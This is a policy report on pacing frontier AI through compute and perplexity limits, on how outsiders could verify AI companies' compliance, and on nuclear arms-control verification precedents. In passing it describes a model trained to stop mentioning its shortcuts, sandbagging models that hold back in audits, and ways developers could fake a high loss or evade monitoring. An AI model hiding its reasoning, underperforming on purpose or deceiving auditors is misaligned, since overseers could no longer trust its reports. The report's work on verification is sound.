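After two years, a model can stay under the threshold with abilities that would once have taken 36 times the permitted compute. An ability that first took 10^26 operations takes less than even the EU's threshold after about 15 months. SB 53's threshold was already more than two years old when the law took effect in January 2026, so at this rate it had eroded nearly fiftyfold. Legislators would have to divide the threshold by six every year to keep it at the same level of ability.

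The rate is uncertain. Two years at threefold a year would erode the line ninefold, and two years at tenfold a year would erode it a hundredfold. The gain also depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run 4 times as efficient. A single sixfold rate may therefore overstate how quickly somebody with a small budget can catch up. It is a better guide for developers just below the line, whose runs are large.

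### Kaplan's disclosure and SB 53

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models took to train.

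SB 53's figure includes reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that Kaplan's figure does too. The models below the line therefore appear to fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, but that definition doesn't support the conclusion that SB 53 no longer applies to Anthropic.

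However, Kaplan wrote "most", and Vladimir Nesov, another participant in that discussion, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding the threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, so Anthropic would still have to publish one. It would avoid only the separate report that a developer must publish when it releases a new frontier model, and only for models below the threshold.

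If Anthropic made one model by continuing to train an earlier one, the law adds the earlier operations to the count. The law doesn't mention operations spent running a different model to produce training data. Kaplan's figure may also leave out those operations, so some of the same models could count differently in Europe.

California's legislators expected some of this. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models behind the frontier may someday pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. It also requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

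### Ability that compute doesn't count

A model can also become more capable after training by working longer on each answer. Models did much better on AISI's simulated network attack when they had a higher token limit, and the extra tokens did not count as training compute. Caputo (2025) warned early in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing rules on larger training runs just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning at run time.

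Distillation leaves another gap. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the training compute. The EU's preamble seems to count the compute used to generate those answers, but if they come from another company's public product, the developer may not know how much that was. A developer can also split up its training. SB 53 prevents the simplest version, in which a second round of training on the same model is counted separately from the first. It is less clear what happens when a developer trains several specialized models separately, each below the threshold, and has them work together.

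Some weapons don't need a large model. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. They argue that because American policy never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, compute "steadily became the objective". This is another example of Goodhart's law, but their evidence is stronger against using compute to measure military danger than against using it as a sign that a general-purpose model needs testing.

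*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a falling compute requirement also makes enforcement harder, because more people can afford a violation and hidden sites get smaller. But the most dangerous abilities may still require a large run. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods cut this by a factor of three. Training an equally capable model would then take about 10^26 operations, right at California's threshold, and a better model would exceed it.

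### What perplexity measures

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. It gives every possible token a probability. Suppose a test passage has four tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64. Because there are four tokens, the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

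Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The two models above have losses of 1.04 and 0.69. A lower loss is better, so a limit on perplexity sets a minimum for the model's loss.

OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured the score on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.69), and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.14).

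If a better pretraining algorithm produces a better predictor with the same amount of compute, perplexity falls but the count of operations stays the same. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity a much better measure than compute, but wasn't sure it was exactly the right one for a limit.

### OpenAI's proposal

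OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores on November 22, 2026, in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI had found less and less reliable. Developers would then set further limits in the same way.

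Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that they want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

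Each limit would apply until developers reached the milestone. Because all developers would share the same limit, none could excuse itself by pointing to a rival with weaker rules, as the competitor clauses in today's frameworks allow. That works only if each developer can tell whether the others are complying, and the proposal doesn't say who would check. It also doesn't set the first limit or a penalty for exceeding it.

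The first limit would be hard to choose. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2, but wrote that he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A loss limit of 0.72, though precise, would therefore not correspond to any known danger.

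### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what a model gains from that training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

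| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These are not isolated cases. Mowshowitz observes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' capabilities began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, during that period. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have done little to slow OpenAI until GPT-5.3, when pretraining started to improve quickly again.

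Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. At 52%, two years of progress would take a little under four years. Ivanov treats halving the pace as the most a limit could achieve, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. He cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

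Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Google's accidental experiment, in which a penalty during training taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, gives this some support. Pretraining on text doesn't reward a model for hiding what it does. But developers were already moving toward reinforcement learning without a cap, so the proposal would add to an existing trend.

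### Faking a high loss

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily change a model's measured perplexity by choosing different training data or a different test format. A developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never predicts the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but giving even one correct token a probability of zero would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that at once. A subtler version might work better. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one in two. Its loss would rise by 0.13 to 0.89, roughly the level of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A little more training could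 probably undo the damage after the measurement.

A developer can even raise its model's loss without making the model worse, by changing how it divides text into tokens. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.90, for a total of 90. If the developer switches to longer tokens, so that the passage has only 80, and the model predicts the whole passage equally well, the total stays at 90 but the average rises to 1.13, which is worse than GPT-3.5's score. Davidmanheim, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to any shared limit than they are.

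A simple solution to this problem is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The choice of test text matters more. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so at present outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses are falling but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. Because a better score would bring developers closer to the limit, they would have no reason to train on the test set to improve their scores, as they might with an ordinary benchmark, but they might make the model do badly on that text alone. The third party would therefore need to keep the text secret or replace it often.

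Even an honest auditor would find some changes hard to classify as gaming or legitimate. A developer might start training its models to predict several tokens at once for good technical reasons, and worsen their scores on the standard test as a result. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because auditors at least have a number to investigate.

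### Which is harder to game?

Training compute is harder to falsify, because a developer that wants a lower count has to hide chips and electricity or use less of them. Perplexity is easier to falsify, but a perplexity threshold is less likely to become outdated as pretraining improves. The table compares SB 53's compute count with the loss measured after pretraining.

| How a developer makes a model more capable | Does the compute count rise? | Does the loss fall? |
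|---|---|---|
| Longer pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| Better pretraining algorithms | No | Yes |
| More reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| More reasoning at run time | No | No |
| Learning from a larger model's answers | Only for the smaller model's own training, as far as the law specifies | Only if the answers are part of pretraining |

A rule that used both would catch the first three, though the compute threshold would still need to be lowered regularly. Neither measure detects extra reasoning at run time, so developers would still need capability tests. Kaplan also favors using several measures at once, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what a limit is meant to control, but they bring back the problems of elicitation and of baselines that nobody can observe.

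Even if developers followed a perplexity limit honestly, they could keep discovering better algorithms without using them in a full-size run. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If somebody stole the unused methods, or a developer abandoned the limit, capabilities could jump quickly toward where they would have been without it. Japan did something similar when it built the Mogami class with turrets it could replace once the treaties expired. Because of the overhang, Larsen and colleagues would also like to restrict research on pretraining algorithms, but that would be much harder to check than a loss, since a new algorithm can be a few lines of code. They support OpenAI's proposal even without that restriction, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

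## What could outsiders check at an AI company?

A third party needs to see evidence to judge whether a developer has respected a limit, and at present the developer decides how much to show. American and Soviet negotiators worked on a similar problem for decades. They agreed on weapon-counting rules, data exchanges, inspections and eventually access to recordings of each other's missile tests. They designed each method to reveal some things and leave others hidden, because neither government would have signed otherwise.

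### Counting, declaring and inspecting

SALT II had counting rules for both launchers and warheads. Under an agreed statement in *1979 SALT II* (1979), once a country had developed and tested a launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted as an intercontinental missile launcher. An analyst only had to recognize the type, and the owner couldn't argue that a particular launcher had another purpose. Both sides could reach the same total without revealing what any launcher held.

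The START treaty of 1991 required each country to declare the number, type and location of the weapons it limited, and gave the other side the right to check those declarations on site. Most inspections involved simple measurement, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). In the first 11 months of New START, a successor treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. The United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

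A declaration gives inspectors a specific statement to test. A treaty can also require that all the weapons it limits stay in listed places. A single missile seen anywhere else is then evidence of a violation, even if nobody has counted the rest.

### Missile telemetry

SALT II let a country encrypt its telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test, unless doing so impeded verification. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American participant who came to oppose the treaty calls this rule a "Catch 22" because the Soviets agreed not to encrypt anything the treaty's provisions covered, but then wouldn't let them cover the measurements the Americans wanted.

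START replaced this arrangement with a duty to share telemetry. Both countries had to broadcast it unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and hand over recordings within 50 days of each flight. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, each country also had to explain how it had encoded the data and give the other a chance to acquire equipment that could play the tapes. It also had to supply an acceleration profile for each stage of the missile and for the dispenser that releases the warheads.

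The same push accelerates a lighter object more, so an analyst can use acceleration to detect a drop in weight. Suppose a dispenser and its warheads weigh 1,000 kilograms, and its engine accelerates them at 1 meter per second squared. If the acceleration rises to 1.25 with the same push, the weight has fallen to 800 kilograms, so the dispenser has released about 200 kilograms. An analyst can count such releases and estimate how much the missile carried.

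START allowed secrecy about things it didn't limit. A country could encrypt data about a missile's front section after it separated from the rest of the missile, on retired missile types and on two flights a year of one current type. It could never encrypt data about how the stages or the dispenser worked. A warhead could also store measurements on board while hot, charged gas blocked radio signals during its descent. It had to broadcast some of these measurements afterward where possible, so the other side could compare them with the tape and detect a doctored recording.

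The treaty gave access to records but didn't require either country to make any particular measurement. A country that had made no relevant measurements could submit an estimate by its own engineers. Similarly, an AI developer that never runs a demanding test has no result to hand over.

The public couldn't use the telemetry exchange to check either government, because the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Telemetry Protocol* barred each country from publishing the other's data without agreement. During the New START talks, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that Russia was resisting continuing the exchange, and the new treaty required the two countries to share only some telemetry.

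### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that no technical expert had derived either number. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such visits.

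Suppose that twenty unexplained tremors occur each year and that one is a secret test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 15% chance of finding it with three visits and a 35% chance with seven. If the country cheats once a year for five years, the chance of catching it at least once is 56% with three visits a year and 88% with seven. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better. Whether a 56% chance is good enough for a government depends on how useful a few secret tests would be and how much risk it is willing to take.

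Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, argues that "adequate" verification is always partly a political choice. Instruments have limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining uncertainty to accept, and some exploit it. For example, a country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science didn't determine either side's standard.

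American governments have tended to call a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Someone still has to decide which violations are significant. Governments can also change the accuracy they require even when the danger hasn't changed, as the Reagan administration did when it began demanding yield measurements accurate to within a factor of 1.3 instead of two.

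### Why access is hard to get

Inspections that reassure one side can also show it where the other is weak. In 1963, an inspector looking for a nuclear test site would also have seen some of the surrounding country. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem is a major reason that arms control is rare. Lamberth and Scharre quote their warning in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that transparency might expose vulnerabilities that a rival could exploit "in an arms race or war".

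The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognize, but a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An inspector who checks will probably see commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are big, use a lot of power, and need chips that few companies can make. But to find out whether a training run crossed a limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected and what they are computing. This information could show a foreign government how quickly its rival can mobilize computing power and which sites do national-security work. A competing company would be at least as interested in how the developer trains its models.

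Daley fears that this could become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis can speed this up because it lets inspectors detect more violations and infer more secrets from the same logs.

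Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Daley concedes that whether this would work against a state's intelligence services is still conjecture.

### Five checks and their readiness

Outsiders have roughly five ways to check an AI developer's statements about a capability threshold.

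| Check | Readiness in 2026 | What it could show about a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | In use, mostly by agreement with developers | What the model can do under the tester's conditions |
| External review of risk reports | In use at Anthropic | Whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence |
| Audits with access to logs and weights | Site visits are feasible now, but the most searching audits aren't | Whether the developer tested as it said, and whether a better test gives a higher score |
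| Hardware attestation of training | Works for small jobs; needs research for the largest models | How much computation the developer used and which procedures it ran |
| Proof of which model produced an output | Needs research for the largest models | Whether outsiders tested the same model that the developer is using |

Only outside testing and audits with access to the weights can measure ability directly. The other checks confirm reasoning, computation or procedure.

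**Outside testing.** The UK's AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Its test of OpenAI's Astra models showed that they could break into a hardened network, which nobody could have learned from chip records. But the result applies only to the version the developer supplied. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a government could pass an inspection and change its software after the inspectors left. An AI developer might do the same without meaning to deceive, since it routinely improves its models after testing them.

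**External review.** A reviewer who sees a company's private figures can show how close a call was, as METR did when it put Anthropic's speedup at 1.97 against a threshold of 2. But if the figures are wrong, the review will be wrong too, unless the reviewer can check some of them against an independent source. START's negotiators made such a check possible by having warheads broadcast some of the measurements recorded on the tapes.

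**Audits.** An auditor with complete logs could find out how many times a developer ran a test, what token limit it set and whether it discarded any high scores. With the weights as well, the auditor could repeat the test without safeguards, or train the model further to see whether it had been holding back. This would be the best available check on sandbagging, though a model might still deceive the auditor. It also requires the most sensitive access, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The auditor could work on the company's machines instead of taking a copy, but would then have to trust them.

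Ansari rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable now. He also describes a proposal for four levels of AI audit, the highest of which includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The proposal describes the highest levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Companies grant most access voluntarily, although a few laws will soon require audits.

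Cloud companies already keep billing records that can show who used how many chips and for how long. Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody was trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false if training jobs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six alarms will be false.

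### What a chip could prove

Some chips have a secure area that can sign a statement about the software they are running, and the chip's owner can't easily forge the signature. This is called hardware attestation. It could let a developer prove, without revealing the model, that it used no more than a certain amount of computation, or that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular score. Nvidia's H100 chip has such a secure area, but according to Ansari's April 2026 review, it works only for jobs on a single chip, while the largest training runs use thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into similar secure areas on Intel's ordinary processors.

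A developer could also keep a record of the training by saving copies of the weights at intervals and listing the data used between them. An inspector then repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that the weights change as recorded. If the developer falsified 1% of the intervals in a long record, an inspector who repeated 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of finding a false one, and one who repeated 300 would have a 95% chance. Nobody has yet developed an efficient and provably secure version of this method for the largest models.

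A third idea is to build a tamper-resistant operation counter into each chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years for it to become widespread enough. If they started now, it would be ready between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari surveys 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, like this one, are the least mature.

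Even perfect attestation wouldn't settle whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. It could prove that the model scored 2 out of 10 on a test, but it couldn't rule out a higher score with better software, more tokens or more effort from the model.

A tester who uses a model over the internet can't tell whether the developer has substituted a weaker one. In principle, secure hardware could sign each answer together with a digital fingerprint of the weights that produced it. The tester could then confirm that the model under test was the one the company's customers or its own researchers were using. For a model spread across many chips, this method has the same technical limits as attestation of training. Ansari describes designs that would use a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to check how a developer deploys its models, but making them physically secure could take several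 years.

None of these methods works at a data center that outsiders don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only about 15% of the total. Its search covered only large facilities, and governments with spies and legal powers could presumably find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the monitoring of known ones does, because there are more buildings to check when a violation takes less computing power.

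### Agreements have a clock

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause in frontier AI development agreed between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, which becomes harder as the gap closes.

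Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret project that starts later therefore catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A cheater who gets caught in time also ends up with 1.0, because the other country restarts its own program. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 32%. That chance is:

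chance of getting caught = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Here m is the monthly rate at which monitoring would detect cheating, and w is the number of months available to respond. As w shrinks, m has to rise, and monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A country gains 1.5 from cooperation (2.5 − 1.0), so it won't accept monitoring that costs more than that.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheater needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
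|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the pause can no longer hold. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and can verify it, the pause can hold until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it can hold until month 31.8, when the scheduled end is too close for a cheater to catch up before it. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause can't hold even at the start. With a two-month delay in responding, it can hold only until month 10.9.

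These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and writes that there is no evidence to guide some of them. The model also leaves out false alarms, and its standard for deterrence is low, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. The more reliable finding is that the time to respond can shrink while both sides comply. This depends on computing power continuing to grow, so the time would shrink more slowly under an agreement that also limited new chips.

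Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets it exposes. If each country judged the harm from exposure to be as great as the cost of inspections, the total would double and the countries would not reach an agreement. This exposure, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, could therefore matter more than any of the delays in the model. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would face the same time pressure, because developers waiting at a limit would keep buying chips.

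### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

Baker makes the most detailed case that it is. He reviewed treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests, and found no known major failure by the strongest verification system of each kind. Weaker systems did fail. International inspectors once focused on the nuclear sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened them. Baker concludes that AI needs secure, affordable ways to inspect chips, and that it needs a limited system now, which governments can expand quickly when they have the will.

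"No known major failure" doesn't rule out successful cheating, which could have gone undetected. Baker's optimism also depends on inspection methods that don't yet exist, and it applies only to training on large numbers of specialized chips. One of his sample rules, in effect a capability threshold, would require a developer to stop training if a model's hacking ability reached a certain level on an objective benchmark. His hardware checks might confirm that the developer ran the benchmark, but not that it seriously tried to get the model's best score.

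Lamberth and Scharre, writing in 2023 about military AI, expect arms control to be difficult but possible in some cases. They advise governments to set limits on things that can be observed from outside. Several Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles, including conventional ones, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. For AI, the equivalent is limiting chips or large training runs. They also observe that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable, which is discouraging for AI.

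Counting has its limits, however. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI "fits poorly" with treaties on things that states can define, limit and monitor. They still favor early restraint, and they want the companies involved before governments and militaries come to depend on the technology. In April 2026 they helped bring together more than 100 experts from governments, universities, American national laboratories and the AI industry to discuss nuclear and biological dangers. This approach draws more on the meetings of scientists that helped prepare for arms control treaties than on the treaties.

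McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that governments build nuclear weapons and keep them locked up, whereas private companies lead in AI and their experts often have a financial interest in the outcome. He nevertheless thinks that rivals can learn from the Cold War habit of reducing risks step by step in return for similar steps by the other side. The difference in ownership matters for inspections because a treaty partner could answer a Soviet refusal by refusing access to its own bases, but an outside auditor has nothing comparable to withhold from a company.

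In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They also argue that China is behind, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. They would rather have the United States deny China chips and chipmaking machines. The article is an opinion piece, and they disclose that Claude largely wrote the middle section, which contains most of the argument about verification.

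Dodge and Hochberg object that Chinese compliance with an agreement would be impossible to verify. If that were true, it would be a good reason for the United States not to sign, but the export controls they favor need much of the same verification. To enforce those controls, a government has to know where the chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg describe buyers getting around the controls with false paperwork and rented cloud access. Such leaks would be a problem for an agreement as well, but an agreement might at least give inspectors a right to enter Chinese data centers.

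They are more convincing when they write that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". An inspector who counted chips before and after a model learned to break into networks would get the same number both times. AISI did detect that change in capability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but only because OpenAI let it run the models with their safeguards off.

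## Who decides that a limit was broken, and what follows?

In January 1961, when much of the expert debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests, Fred Iklé asked in *After Detection* (1961) what a government would do once it had detected one. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had set out his reasoning a year earlier in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960). He argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may react politically, rearm to where it would have been without the agreement, or go further.

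Suppose a violator would gain 10 from a violation and lose 5 from the reaction. It still gains 5 even if detection is certain. If it would lose 30 from the reaction, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to cancel the gain. Better instruments therefore can't deter a violator that would lose less from the reaction than it gains from the violation.

In March 1935, Germany announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription. The Treaty of Versailles forbade both, so other countries didn't need to detect the violations. Three months later, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% the size of its own, far larger than Versailles allowed. Britain wanted some limit on German ships without having to fight a war to enforce the old one.

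Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called this the fundamental compliance question. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican who had advised on the SALT negotiations, thought Washington kept avoiding it. He complained that the debate over Soviet violations had become quibbling over technical and legal trivia, when the real issue was the state of American forces after two decades of arms control.

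### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defenses, created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle complaints. American and Soviet delegations met in private, usually in Geneva, and could make decisions only if both agreed. There was no judge to settle disputes between them.

This was good enough for small problems, where neither government had to give up much. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and agreed to delay sea trials of replacement submarines until they had finished. After Soviet complaints, the United States shrank the shelters that blocked the view of some of its missile silos from space.

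In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one in the interior could help direct a missile defense. This one stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia. The Soviets said it was for tracking satellites, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. American officials replied that it looked almost identical to known early-warning radars and pointed the wrong way for tracking satellites.

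The United States raised the radar with the commission, but the dispute was not resolved there. In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he called it a violation without qualification. In 1987 the Soviets let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished building, then suspended construction. The next year the Reagan administration made the radar's removal a condition for any new treaty on strategic weapons. In September 1989 the Soviets agreed to dismantle it without conditions, and in October their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it had been a violation. According to later Soviet accounts, the military had picked the site because building there was cheaper than building on the permafrost of the far north.

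It took six years to settle the violation, even though it was visible from space, the rule was fairly specific, and the commission had the evidence. It was settled after Moscow got a new leadership that wanted a treaty more than it wanted the radar.

Reagan's 1985 report made the Krasnoyarsk charge, which was correct, and also charged that Soviet nuclear tests had probably exceeded 150 kilotons, which later evidence mostly failed to support. A commission that can act only by agreement leaves both correct and mistaken accusations unresolved, and the public has no way to tell them apart.

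### The INF commission

The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission also worked by agreement. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, and the commission discussed the charge in 2016 and 2017. Russia disputed the range of its 9M729 missile. According to the United States, Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher but only shorter distances from a mobile one. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers and reporters, but they could not determine the missile's range from the canister.

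The United States left the treaty that August. Sixteen days later, it flew a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometers, which the treaty would have forbidden. This is Iklé's third consequence, in which the injured country returns to where it would have been without the agreement. Leaving may have been justified, but it also made Russia's missile legal.

### Iran's heavy water

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set up a Joint Commission of eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the European Union. The commission could both hear complaints and interpret the deal.

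In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported that the commission had secretly granted exemptions. Under them, some low-enriched uranium stuck in waste didn't count toward Iran's 300-kilogram limit, and Iran could keep 19 shielded chambers, used for handling radioactive material, that were larger than the deal allowed. The institute said some Iranian facilities would otherwise have missed the compliance deadline. American officials replied that the commission was applying the deal, not loosening it.

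Both accounts are plausible. If nobody can readily recover the uranium from the waste, counting it would have put Iran over the limit for no benefit. But the decisions were secret until the governments published them in December 2016, so outsiders couldn't judge that before then.

Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country make plutonium, twice exceeded the deal's figure of 130 metric tons that year. International inspectors measured 130.9 tons in February and 130.1 in November, which were 0.7% and less than 0.1% over. Iran argued that the figure was only an estimate of its needs, and the deal did describe it that way. The inspectors reported the excess anyway, and Iran shipped 11 tons abroad within weeks. Nobody had to decide whether Iran had violated the deal, which was probably the best outcome for an excess this small.

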